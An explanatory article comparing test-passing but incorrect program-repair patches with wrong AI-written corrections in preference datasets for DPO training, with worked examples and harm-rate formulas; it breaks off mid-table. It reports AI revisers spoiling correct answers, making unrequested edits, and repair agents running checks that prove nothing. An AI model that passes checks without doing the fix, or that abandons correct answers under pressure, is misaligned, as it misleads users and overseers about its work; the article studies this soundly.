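# Wrong synthetic corrections in preference data: lessons from program repair patches that pass tests but are incorrect

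## Program repair, passing tests and preference pairs

Automated program repair tools write a change (a patch) to a faulty program and usually accept it if the program's tests pass. Researchers have known for more than a decade that some patches accepted this way are incorrect, because the program still misbehaves on inputs that no test covers.

A similar problem occurs in training language models. Developers often train a model on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). One easy way to produce a pair is to have a language model, called the reviser, revise a response, and then to mark the revision, called a correction, as chosen. Some corrections are wrong. Repair researchers have spent years finding out how often accepted patches are wrong and which checks catch them. Only part of what they learned applies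 to corrections, because a response may be a paragraph of advice rather than a program.

### The repair loop

A repair tool starts with a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. The failing tests expose the bug, and the passing tests record behaviour the patch must preserve. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) divides repair into three phases: locating suspicious code, generating candidate patches, and running the tests on each candidate to discard those that fail.

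*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how GenProg, an early repair tool for C programs, works. GenProg finds statements that run during failing tests and edits them by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. It scores each candidate patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes. It then selects candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, and recombines and mutates them to produce new candidates. GenProg repeats this process until a candidate passes every test or time runs out.

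Other tools don't guess at patches. Nopol, for instance, turns the tests into a logical constraint and uses a solver to find code that satisfies it, but the evidence for the patch is still that the tests pass. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes the current generation of tools, in which a language model reads a bug report, edits files, runs commands and tries again until it has a candidate patch or has used up its budget. These agents often write some of the tests as well.

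### A patch that passes its tests and is wrong

Take a function that should return the largest integer in a non-empty list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function comes with two tests: `[2, 5]` should give 5, and `[-3, -1]` should give −1. The second test fails because no negative number is greater than the starting value of 0. A repair tool that tries other constants will soon reach `best = -1`. Both tests now pass, and the tool stops. The right repair is to start from the first number in the list.

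| Input | Right answer | `best = 0` | `best = -1` | `best = numbers[0]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[2, 5]` (tested) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `[-3, -1]` (tested) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| `[-7, -4]` (untested) | −4 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

A *plausible* patch passes every test used to accept it. A *correct* patch gives the intended behaviour on all valid inputs, including untested ones. An *overfitting* patch is plausible but not correct. Both repairs in the table are plausible, but `best = -1` is overfitting.

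In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the output of three early tools and distinguished plausible patches from correct ones. Most of the patches they examined were wrong. Smith and colleagues borrowed the term "overfitting" from machine learning, where it describes a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They had the tool generate patches using one test suite, then evaluated them with an independent one. Before these two studies, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers mostly counted patches that passed the tests and seldom considered whether they were correct. Some of those patches were not even plausible, because a few of the acceptance scripts that Qi and colleagues inspected checked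 only that the program exited with code 0, whatever its output.

Whether a patch is correct depends on which inputs are valid. Starting from −1000 would also pass both tests. In a general-purpose function, that patch overfits because it fails on `[-5000, -2000]`. In a program that only handles temperatures in degrees Celsius, it is correct because no temperature goes that low.

Overfitting patches also fail in different ways. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) divides the possible inputs into those the original program gets wrong and those it gets right. A patch that fixes only part of the first group is an incomplete fix, and a patch that breaks part of the second introduces a regression. The original function is wrong for every list whose largest number is negative. Changing the starting value to −1 fixes only the lists whose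 largest number is exactly −1 and breaks nothing, so it is an incomplete fix with no regression.

Another patch drops the loop and returns the last number in the list. It also passes both tests. It gets `[-7, -4]` right too, so a tester who added only that case would catch the −1 patch and miss this one. But it fails on `[5, 2]`, which the original function handled correctly.

### The oracle

Each of these verdicts needs some source for the right answer, which software testers call the oracle. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that the oracle may be an assertion already in the test suite, a newly written test, a reference implementation or a human reviewer's judgement. Each of these sources fails in different ways.

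A failed test refutes a patch, provided that the test itself ran properly, but a pass leaves open whether the patch is correct. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) builds its method on Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal errors but can never establish that there are none. Some passes are hardly evidence of a repair. The test on `[2, 5]` passes on the unrepaired function, so it can catch regressions but can't show whether the bug was fixed. Passes like that are common. Xu and Wu had a language-model agent attempt 110 repair tasks, captured the checks it ran after it began editing, and replayed each one on the original buggy code. Of the passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% did not distinguish the repaired program from the broken one.

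Adding tests helps only if their expected answers are right. Many test generators record the program's current behavior as the expected answer, and Yu and colleagues warn that this can write the bug into the tests. If such a generator ran on the version with `best = 0`, the expected answer for `[-7, -4]` would be 0, and the correct patch would fail.

The developer's own fix is a better guide, and a patch that matches it can be accepted without further argument. But there are often several right answers, and matching accepts only one of them. Returning the last element of the sorted list is just as correct as starting from the first number, though the code is very different. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developer's version.

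Human review is the remaining check, but reviewers can disagree about whether a patch is correct. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) describes a case in which three repair tools independently produced the same patch for a Java charting library. One team of analysts had labelled it correct, another overfitting, and the third "unknown". Outside annotators called it overfitting. Ye and colleagues then discussed it by email with two of the teams, and everyone in that exchange agreed that the patch was correct. The patch changed one line of a program with a known bug and a known fix, and a reviewer of prose can hardly expect a more favourable case.

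### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference pairs also have oracles, which vary in quality. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup in which a model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. A judge model can replace the person. In some datasets, nobody looks at the individual answers. For example, *DCRM* (2025) describes pairs in which the chosen response always comes from the model with the higher overall ranking. With corrections, the reviser's version becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one, as in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

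Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a model on such pairs without first building a separate reward model to score responses. For a single pair, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right] \right)
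$$

and training lowers the average of this quantity over the dataset. The symbols are:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
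- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference; a larger value holds it closer.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural ones.

Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The loss falls when the chosen response's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update moves the fractions in this direction, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

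At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to about 0.626. The bracket and the loss would be the same if the chosen response instead became half as likely as before and the rejected one an eighth as likely.

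This second outcome does happen. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a small model (410 million parameters) with standard DPO and found that the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90, while that of rejected responses fell by 26.35. Because the rejected responses fell further, the run succeeded by the measure that DPO optimises.

The preference model behind the DPO loss has the same limitation. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so a pair of excellent answers can yield the same preference data as a pair of terrible ones.

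### Better than the other, or good

The largest-integer example makes an ordinary preference pair. The prompt asks for the function, the rejected response has `best = 0`, and the chosen response has `best = -1`. Someone who sees this pair in a dataset may correctly infer that the chosen response is better than the rejected one, since it is right on every list where the rejected one is right and on some others. They may also wrongly infer that the chosen response is good.

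The DPO loss uses only the claim that the chosen response is better than the rejected one, but the result also depends on whether the chosen response is good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset in which chosen responses rate about 8 out of 10 and rejected ones about 6. Every label is correct, but a model whose responses already rate 9 may still get worse if training makes the chosen responses more likely. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, roughly 80% of the chosen responses came from a model weaker than the one the researchers wanted to train.

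Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that, at the optimum, the trained model's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a power of the ratio of how often the response appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected. On this pair, `best = -1` therefore gains probability at the expense of `best = 0`, and the correct function is neither chosen nor rejected. They also prove that a good response absent from the data keeps its old probability. Taken literally, that seems too strong for a neural network, in which all responses share the same weights. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, the log-probability of unrelated responses dropped by 27.55. A safer reading is that the correct function may become more or less likely as a by-product, but nothing in the pair directly rewards or penalizes it.

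Experiments also suggest that the absolute quality of the chosen response matters. *AIR* (2025) reports that, with the score gap between the two responses controlled, training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points overall. This is a reason to know the chosen response's score, but it doesn't yet justify discarding every low-scoring pair, because pairs in which the chosen response is better but still wrong can help in some settings.

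The chosen response may not be better than the rejected one, either. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular datasets, the rejected response has a reward score at least as high as the chosen one. Reward scores can be wrong, so this figure is rough.

A *wrong correction* is a correction that was accepted as an improvement but is still incorrect, or is worse than the response it replaced. Both kinds can pass the same two tests. On random lists of two integers, with positive and negative numbers equally likely, the original function fails about a quarter of the time, and the −1 patch fails very slightly less often. The patch that returns the last number fails about half the time, so it is much worse than the original function.

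### The correspondence and where it stops

| Program repair | Correction data | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy program | Original response (rejected) | `best = 0` |
| Patch | Correction (chosen) | `best = -1` |
| Test suite | Acceptance check: a test, a judge model, a reviewer, or nothing | The two tests |
| Developer's fix | Ideal answer | `best = numbers[0]` |

The row for the test suite is the weakest, because most text has no check that a computer can run. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print a correction that shows how little of a response such a check might cover. A user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is as an example. The original answer gives the number of Paris restaurants as two in one sentence and three in the next. The correction gives it as three throughout, which a short script could confirm. The correction also mentions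 that Paris is known as a culinary capital, and both versions conclude that the example is "Highly Relevant". A script can't determine whether this is what the user needed. Their recipe also makes the revised answer the chosen one without evaluating it separately, much as if a repair tool accepted every patch it wrote without running the tests.

Program repair also begins with a known fault, because at least one test fails. A reviser that goes through a whole dataset rewrites every response without a failing test to show which ones are wrong, so it can introduce errors into responses that were already correct.

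Often nobody has written an ideal answer to compare a correction with. A program can also have several correct repairs, but they must all agree wherever the specification determines the output. Two good replies to a request for advice may agree on almost nothing, so a correction's distance from a single reference answer is poor evidence that it is wrong.

Program repair has to produce a working program, whereas preference training needs a ranking. A maintainer who merges `best = -1` still has a broken function, but ranking `best = -1` above `best = 0` is correct. The share of overfitting patches in a repair study is therefore not an estimate of the share of harmful pairs in a preference dataset, even where the tests and error rates look similar. A bad patch damages the program it is merged into, while training on a wrong correction changes a model's weights and can affect its answers to unrelated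 prompts.

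## Generating corrections and measuring how often revision does harm

A wrong correction gets into a preference dataset when a reviser damages a response, or fails to fix it, and no later check catches the mistake. Several well-known pipelines do almost no checking after revision, so the quality of their data depends on how often the reviser does harm.

### CLAIR: one small revision per answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' recipe, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), uses a stronger model to revise answers from the model being trained. In their experiments, GPT-4-turbo revised answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They prompted GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher who must "minimally improve" a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying everything that needs no correction.

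The edits are kept small so that the revision shares much of its text with the original, and more of what differs should relate to quality. Two answers written independently differ in length, order, tone and much else, and training can use any of these differences to lower the loss. In the CLAIR pairs, the two responses shared 43% of their combined vocabulary on average, compared with 18% for pairs of answers from unrelated models.

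The researchers started with 32,000 prompts and kept about 29,000 pairs. They threw out revisions that broke the requested format or changed the length too much, which mostly happened when GPT-4-turbo misunderstood the prompt. A fluent revision of normal length passes both filters even if it is incorrect.

In the exchange about Paris restaurants, GPT-4-turbo corrected the count but also added the remark about Paris as a culinary capital, which is not in the user's table, and the fact that 60% of the restaurants are in Paris. It also removed a closing question that asked for the user's own view. The user requested none of these other changes, although the instruction to be "more engaging" encourages them. Because the pair has a single label, training on it favours the correct count, the remark about Paris and the absence of the question together.

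To test the recipe, the researchers built three more datasets from the same prompts:

- In the *on-policy judge* dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one.
- In the *off-policy judge* dataset, the two answers came from other models.
- In *Stronger Preferred*, GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer, which automatically became the chosen response over Llama's.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with several objectives and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before this training. The best CLAIR run added 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The best runs on the other datasets added 4.65, 2.70 and 2.45 points, in the order listed.

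The 7.65 figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints in one training run, and the average across them was 2.93. The result also depends on APO-zero, a training objective that the researchers designed alongside CLAIR. With plain DPO, the CLAIR pairs raised the score by 0.55 points at the best checkpoint but lowered it by 1.68 on average, while the on-policy judge pairs raised it by 4.00 at best and 0.56 on average. On a later version of the benchmark with different questions, DPO did about equally well on both datasets. These results therefore don't show that revisions are better training data than judged samples for DPO.

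It is also unclear why CLAIR worked when it did. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues credit the small edits, because Stronger Preferred also took its chosen responses from GPT-4-turbo but lowered the score by 5.00 points at its best DPO checkpoint. Pan and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that sharper contrast helps mainly by improving the chosen responses. That explanation fits this comparison poorly, since GPT-4-turbo's own answers were probably at least as good as its light edits of a weaker model's answers. The recipe doesn't measure how many revisions were correct, so the effect of the wrong ones on these scores is unknown.

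### Critics, commits and a trained improver

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeFavor, a method for training models to judge which of two programs is better. It makes training pairs in two ways.

In Critic-Evol, Llama-3-8B-Instruct drafts solutions to 50,661 coding instructions. A larger critic model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, reviews each draft and either accepts it or names a defect and revises the code. The critic accepted 17.9% of the drafts and revised the rest, which gave 41,595 pairs. Allowing the critic to accept a draft is an advantage over CLAIR's prompt, which always calls for an improvement. But the critic reviews only the drafts, not its own revisions. It finds the fault, writes the fix and so determines the label. If it breaks working code to fix a fault that doesn't exist, no later step would reveal the error.

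Liu and colleagues used test results to label the correctness pairs in CodePrefBench, their evaluation benchmark, but they describe no tests on the training pairs. They explain that arbitrary code is hard to execute because it may be incomplete or need particular hardware and software versions. Someone building preference data may therefore be unable to run the tests that program repair tools rely on, even when the data is code.

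Commit-Instruct starts from 22,469 commits that developers made to Python code. The critic model explains each commit, discards it if it is trivial or ambiguous, and otherwise rewrites the code from before and after the change as a pair with a matching instruction. It discarded 8.1% of the commits and produced 20,641 pairs. Developers usually change code to improve it, which gives some human support for preferring the later version. However, the preferred code is the model's rewrite of the developer's code, and rewriting can introduce errors. The researchers also stripped comments from the Critic-Evol code, because a model's comments can make faulty code "sound right".

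Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, train a model to revise answers. Their method, SynPO, starts with 18,000 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them. The current model answers the same prompts, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the initial model to turn those answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy, called the response improver, then revises the current model's answers to 50,000 new machine-written prompts. The process repeats for four rounds.

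The improver revises an answer from the current model, and the revision becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is a separate answer from the initial model. After the first round, the current model is usually better than the initial one, so the improver could damage a good answer and still produce something better than the rejected response. A small scoring model then keeps only the pairs with a large gap in score. Because this filter compares the revision with the rejected response, a damaged answer can pass it.

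SynPO did well on its main measure, AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 6.6% to 34.0% for Mistral-7B and from 5.4% to 32.1% for Llama-3-8B. But a judge model's preferences are weak evidence about factual errors, and these win rates don't measure how often the improver introduced them.

### What changed in 2026

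*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) is the closest descendant of CLAIR. It starts with tutors' replies to pupils who have made a mistake in maths. Claude Sonnet 4 revises each flawed reply four times, improving one aspect each time, such as locating the mistake or making the next step clear. It then writes a fifth version that improves all four aspects. Every revision is automatically ranked above the original, and the fifth version above the other four. An auditor who reads one of these pairs at least knows which aspects the edit was meant to improve.

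They also run the process in reverse, with Claude making one aspect of a reply that human annotators had rated well worse. The original becomes the chosen response, and since Claude doesn't edit it, revision can't damage it. The label can still be wrong if the supposedly worse version is just as good.

There is no filter on individual pairs, but two annotators checked a sample of about 125 pairs each and agreed with 97% and 92% of the rankings. The error rate for corrections alone may be higher than the 3–8% this suggests, because the sample also included deliberately damaged replies, which are probably easier to rank, and because agreeing with a proposed ranking is easier than choosing blind. Both agreement rates are still well above Claude's as a judge, which matched human preferences only 66% of the time when ranking existing pairs of replies.

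Other recent pipelines leave the reviser much less freedom. *EAVer* (2026) trains an agent that searches for evidence and labels each claim in a long text as supported or unsupported. The agent's original output becomes the rejected response, and the chosen response is the same output with only the labels changed to match a reference. Of the 794 pairs, 405 change a wrong "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 do the opposite, so a model can't satisfy all of them by labeling every claim "unsupported". Such an edit can introduce a wrong label only if the reference is wrong. A drawback is that any notes in which the agent argued for the wrong label stay in the chosen response.

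*Q-Reflector* (2026) builds preference pairs without a reviser. A model looks at screenshots from before and after an action in a graphical interface, then gives a verdict and an explanation. The researchers sample five responses per case. Those whose verdict matches an audited label can become chosen responses, and those with the opposite verdict can become rejected ones. This produced 559 pairs from 880 cases. The researchers choose responses by verdict alone, and they warn that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

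Both pipelines need an answer key, and the key covers only part of the response. The tutors' replies have no such key, and Petukhova and Kochmar rely on the reviser much as CLAIR did in 2024.

### Four transitions

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) sorts outcomes into four transitions, according to whether the response is right or wrong before and after revision. This assumes that one rule can mark both versions. If the revision always becomes the chosen response, each transition gives a different kind of preference pair.

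| Transition | Effect of the revision | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | Keeps a correct answer | The label depends on something other than correctness |
| Right to wrong | Spoils a correct answer | The wrong answer is the chosen one |
| Wrong to right | Repairs an error | The right answer is the chosen one |
| Wrong to wrong | Leaves an error, perhaps a smaller one | Both answers are wrong |

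The *harm rate* is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. The *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that it makes right:

$$
h = \frac{\text{right to wrong}}{\text{right to right} + \text{right to wrong}}
\qquad
r = \frac{\text{wrong to right}}{\text{wrong to right} + \text{wrong to wrong}}
$$

If a share $p$ of the answers is right at first, revision changes accuracy by

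$$
\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,h .
$$

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity and calls the two quantities the correction rate and the corruption rate. The identity holds exactly for any set of answers marked by the same rule before and after revision.

The table shows the results for two starting accuracies in an invented example where a reviser with a 4% harm rate and a 30% recovery rate revises 1,000 answers.

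| | 90% right at first | 50% right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 864 | 480 |
| Right to wrong | 36 | 20 |
| Wrong to right | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong to wrong | 70 | 350 |
| Accuracy after revision | 89.4% | 63.0% |

When 900 answers are right at first, revision changes correctness in 66 pairs, and in 36 of them (55%) the chosen answer is wrong. The number of right answers only falls to 894, so someone who compared only the totals could easily miss this. When 500 answers are right at first, the same reviser makes 20 right answers wrong and corrects 150 wrong ones, so the chosen answer is wrong in only 12% of the pairs where correctness changes.

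In general, the share is $ph / (ph + (1-p)r)$. In this example, it exceeds one half when the starting accuracy exceeds about 88%. Reitich points out that the recovery rate needed to break even rises steeply with starting accuracy. It is 3 times the harm rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. A pipeline that helped an earlier model can therefore hurt a more accurate one, even if the reviser's harm and recovery rates stay the same.

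The comparison reverses when we count every incorrect chosen response, with 106 in the first column (36 spoiled and 70 never repaired) and 370 in the second. With a strong starting model, more of the pairs that bear on correctness have reversed labels, while with a weak one, more of the chosen responses are wrong, though many of those may still be better than the responses they replaced. The "error rate" of a correction dataset could refer to either measure.

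Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to work out how often revision spoils correct answers and how often it repairs wrong ones. Reitich reanalyses a 2024 result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. It may have spoiled 8 answers and repaired none, spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 that were wrong, or anything in between. In a preference dataset made from those revisions, the chosen answer would be wrong in 65% to 100% of the pairs where revision changed whether the answer was correct.

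### Measured rates

Zhang had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then reconsider their own answers with no new information. The tasks were yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), and questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). The table shows the six cases for which the paper gives representative counts. The last column, calculated from those counts, shows the share of answers that went from right to wrong among all those whose correctness changed.

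| Model and task | Right at first | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Changed for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 14% |
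| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 19% |

The two Llama models have the same recovery rate, but the smaller one has more than three times the harm rate. Yet only 10% of the smaller model's changes were for the worse, compared with 57% of the larger model's, because the smaller model started with so few right answers that revision could make wrong.

The model's starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a group of models that included this one averaged 86.5% on a sample of GSM8K before any correction. Zhang cautions that token limits and answer-extraction rules can alter the measured transitions, so some of the recoveries may have fixed the answer's format rather than its arithmetic.

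Across all combinations of model and task, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The tested models do not include commercial frontier models.

Tie and colleagues report more favourable results, with gains on most tasks across a range of correction methods. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, added 22 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The models averaged only 18.6% there before correction, so they had few right answers to lose. On GSM8K, where they started far higher, the correction methods lowered scores by 1.4 points on average. Models with built-in reasoning gained little from further correction. The identity predicts this pattern, but these are net changes, so the harm rates behind them could be large or small.

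Reitich gave a model 357 programs that already passed their unit tests and had it revise them. Afterwards 28 failed, a harm rate of 8%. When the model also received a helper artifact made by another model, 100 failed, or 28%. The programs, the reviser, the core instruction and the tests were the same in both runs, so the result shows that extra material in the prompt can do harm. Of the measurements here, this one is closest to the regressions that repair researchers study. Because all the programs were correct at the start, the experiment could not measure a recovery rate.

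*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested a much lighter intervention, the question "Are you sure?". GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its correct answers, while the models that the paper classes as compliant abandoned none. Each model had only 20 correct answers, so GPT-5.2's 20% is four answers, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and models answer questions, then showed them their answers again and let them change them. On multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, the five models' accuracy hardly changed. When the task was to give the star rating, from 1 to 10, that went with a film review, revision raised every model's squared error, by between 5% and 29%, while the average error of the human annotators fell by 18%. Rating a review is closer to judging prose than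 solving a maths problem is, so this result is a warning for anyone who has a model polish open-ended text. Part of the damage came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. Telling the models to revise only if they found a specific error reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

### What makes revision safer

Other experiments also suggest that the wording of the instruction affects how often revision does harm. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell under all five, but it fell least under a neutral instruction to double-check. Stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that some methods with high rates of self-correction have poor final accuracy, and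 suggests that they force corrections where none are needed. CLAIR has this weakness because it prompts the reviser to improve every answer.

Too much caution can make revision pointless. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B had to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. Revision didn't spoil any correct answers or fix any wrong ones, so the model had 533 of 1,319 maths problems right both before and after.

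The relative strength of the two models also matters. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to Llama 3.2 and Mistral, then had each model solve them again with the other's worked solution in view. Llama was right 84% of the time on its own. With Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its wrong answers but got 114 wrong that it had previously gotten right. Mistral was right only 35% of the time on its own. With Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10. The models in this experiment solved each problem afresh instead of editing an answer, but Tao and colleagues found that when models revised each other's answers, improvements were also more likely if the reviser was the stronger model. CLAIR's harm rate may therefore be lower than the self-revision figures suggest, at least while the target model is much weaker than its reviser.

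Tao and colleagues also measured how models revise when told whether their first answer was right, but not what the right answer is. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers and repaired between 17% and 41% of the wrong ones. Random guessing among the three remaining options would have repaired 33%, so only two of the five models clearly did better than chance. The weaker models benefited mainly by leaving correct answers alone.

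A failing test gives a repair tool this kind of signal before it starts. In the invented dataset with 900 right answers, a builder who could revise only the 100 wrong ones would get the same 30 repairs and none of the 36 spoiled answers. Most text has no such test. Zhang tried to predict from the first answer alone whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers predicted to benefit raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every predictor was tested on data separate from its training data.

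Another option is to make several corrections and compare them. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sample eight solutions to a maths problem, put each through four rounds of criticism and correction, and take the most common final answer. Individual corrections were noisy, and the vote suppressed errors that appeared in only a few of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 58.0% of the problems in MATH500 this way, against 29.4% with a vote over eight uncorrected solutions, though it used more computation. A dataset builder could use the same kind of vote to choose among corrections when responses end in a short answer, but a response such as a paragraph of advice has no final answer to count.

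The model that wrote the original could also decide whether to accept the correction, but it might favour its own draft. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on corrections that a program had confirmed to follow the user's instructions. Models accepted these corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a model that had not written the draft. The estimated gap was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so a moderate bias remains possible. When models rejected a verified correction to their own draft, 97% of their stated reasons cited a supposed flaw. Some of those flaws may have been real, since the program checked only whether the text followed the instructions.

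None of these rates can simply be carried over to a new dataset. Reitich found that rates pooled over easy and hard arithmetic problems could predict poorly once the mix of problems changed, and that separate rates for each group did better on average. To measure the rates for a new dataset, its builder has to grade the same responses before and after revision, by the same rule, on prompts like those in the dataset.

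No single rule can check whether an open-ended response is right, but a builder can apply the method to one property at a time. In the Paris example, the revision counts as a recovery under the rule that the count must match the table, because it corrects the count. It also counts as harm under the rule that every claim about the restaurants must come from the table, because it introduces at least one claim that doesn't.

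## Estimating how many accepted corrections are wrong

Harm and recovery rates describe the corrections a reviser writes. Many dataset builders then keep only the corrections that pass a check, so the number of wrong corrections in the finished dataset depends on both the reviser and the check.

### The share of wrong items among accepted ones

Let $p$ be the proportion of candidate corrections that are correct, $f$ the false-acceptance rate (the proportion of incorrect candidates that the check accepts) and $t$ the proportion of correct candidates that it accepts. Out of all candidates, a fraction $pt$ is correct and passes, and a fraction $(1-p)f$ is incorrect and passes. The share of wrong items among the accepted ones is therefore

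$$
w = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pt} .
$$

"Wrong" can mean either incorrect or worse than the original response, as long as the meaning is the same for all three quantities. Without a check, $f$ and $t$ both equal 1, so the wrong share is $1-p$. CLAIR is close to this case because its two filters cover only format and length.

Suppose a check accepts 10% of incorrect candidates and 95% of correct ones. The table shows how many of 1,000 candidates would pass. The first two rows use the accuracy after revision from the earlier invented example, in which the reviser had a 4% harm rate.

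| Candidates that are correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.4% | 849 | 11 | 1% |
| 63% | 599 | 37 | 6% |
| 20% | 190 | 80 | 30% |
| 5% | 48 | 95 | 67% |

The check is equally accurate in every row, but it faces more incorrect candidates in the lower ones. Writing the formula as odds makes this easier to see:

$$
\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{f}{t} .
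$$

This check divides the odds that an item is wrong by 9.5. When only 5% of candidates are correct, there are 19 incorrect candidates for each correct one before the check and two after it. To reduce the share of accepted corrections that are wrong to 5% on such prompts, the check would need a false-acceptance rate of about 0.26%.

A builder who has measured $f$ and $t$ on a graded sample can estimate $p$ from the overall acceptance rate $a$, since $p = (a-f)/(t-f)$. If a check passed 10% of incorrect candidates in the graded sample and passes 14% of all candidates for some group of prompts, most of the candidates it passes in that group are probably wrong. The estimate is unreliable when $a$ is this close to $f$, because if the false-acceptance rate were actually 14%, none of the candidates would be correct.

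### Retrying until something passes

When a correction fails the check, the obvious next step is to ask the reviser for another. Suppose 80% of candidates are correct on 500 easy prompts and 5% are correct on 500 hard ones. The builder uses the same check as before and keeps the first candidate that passes.

| | Accepted | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts, one attempt | 390 | 10 | 3% |
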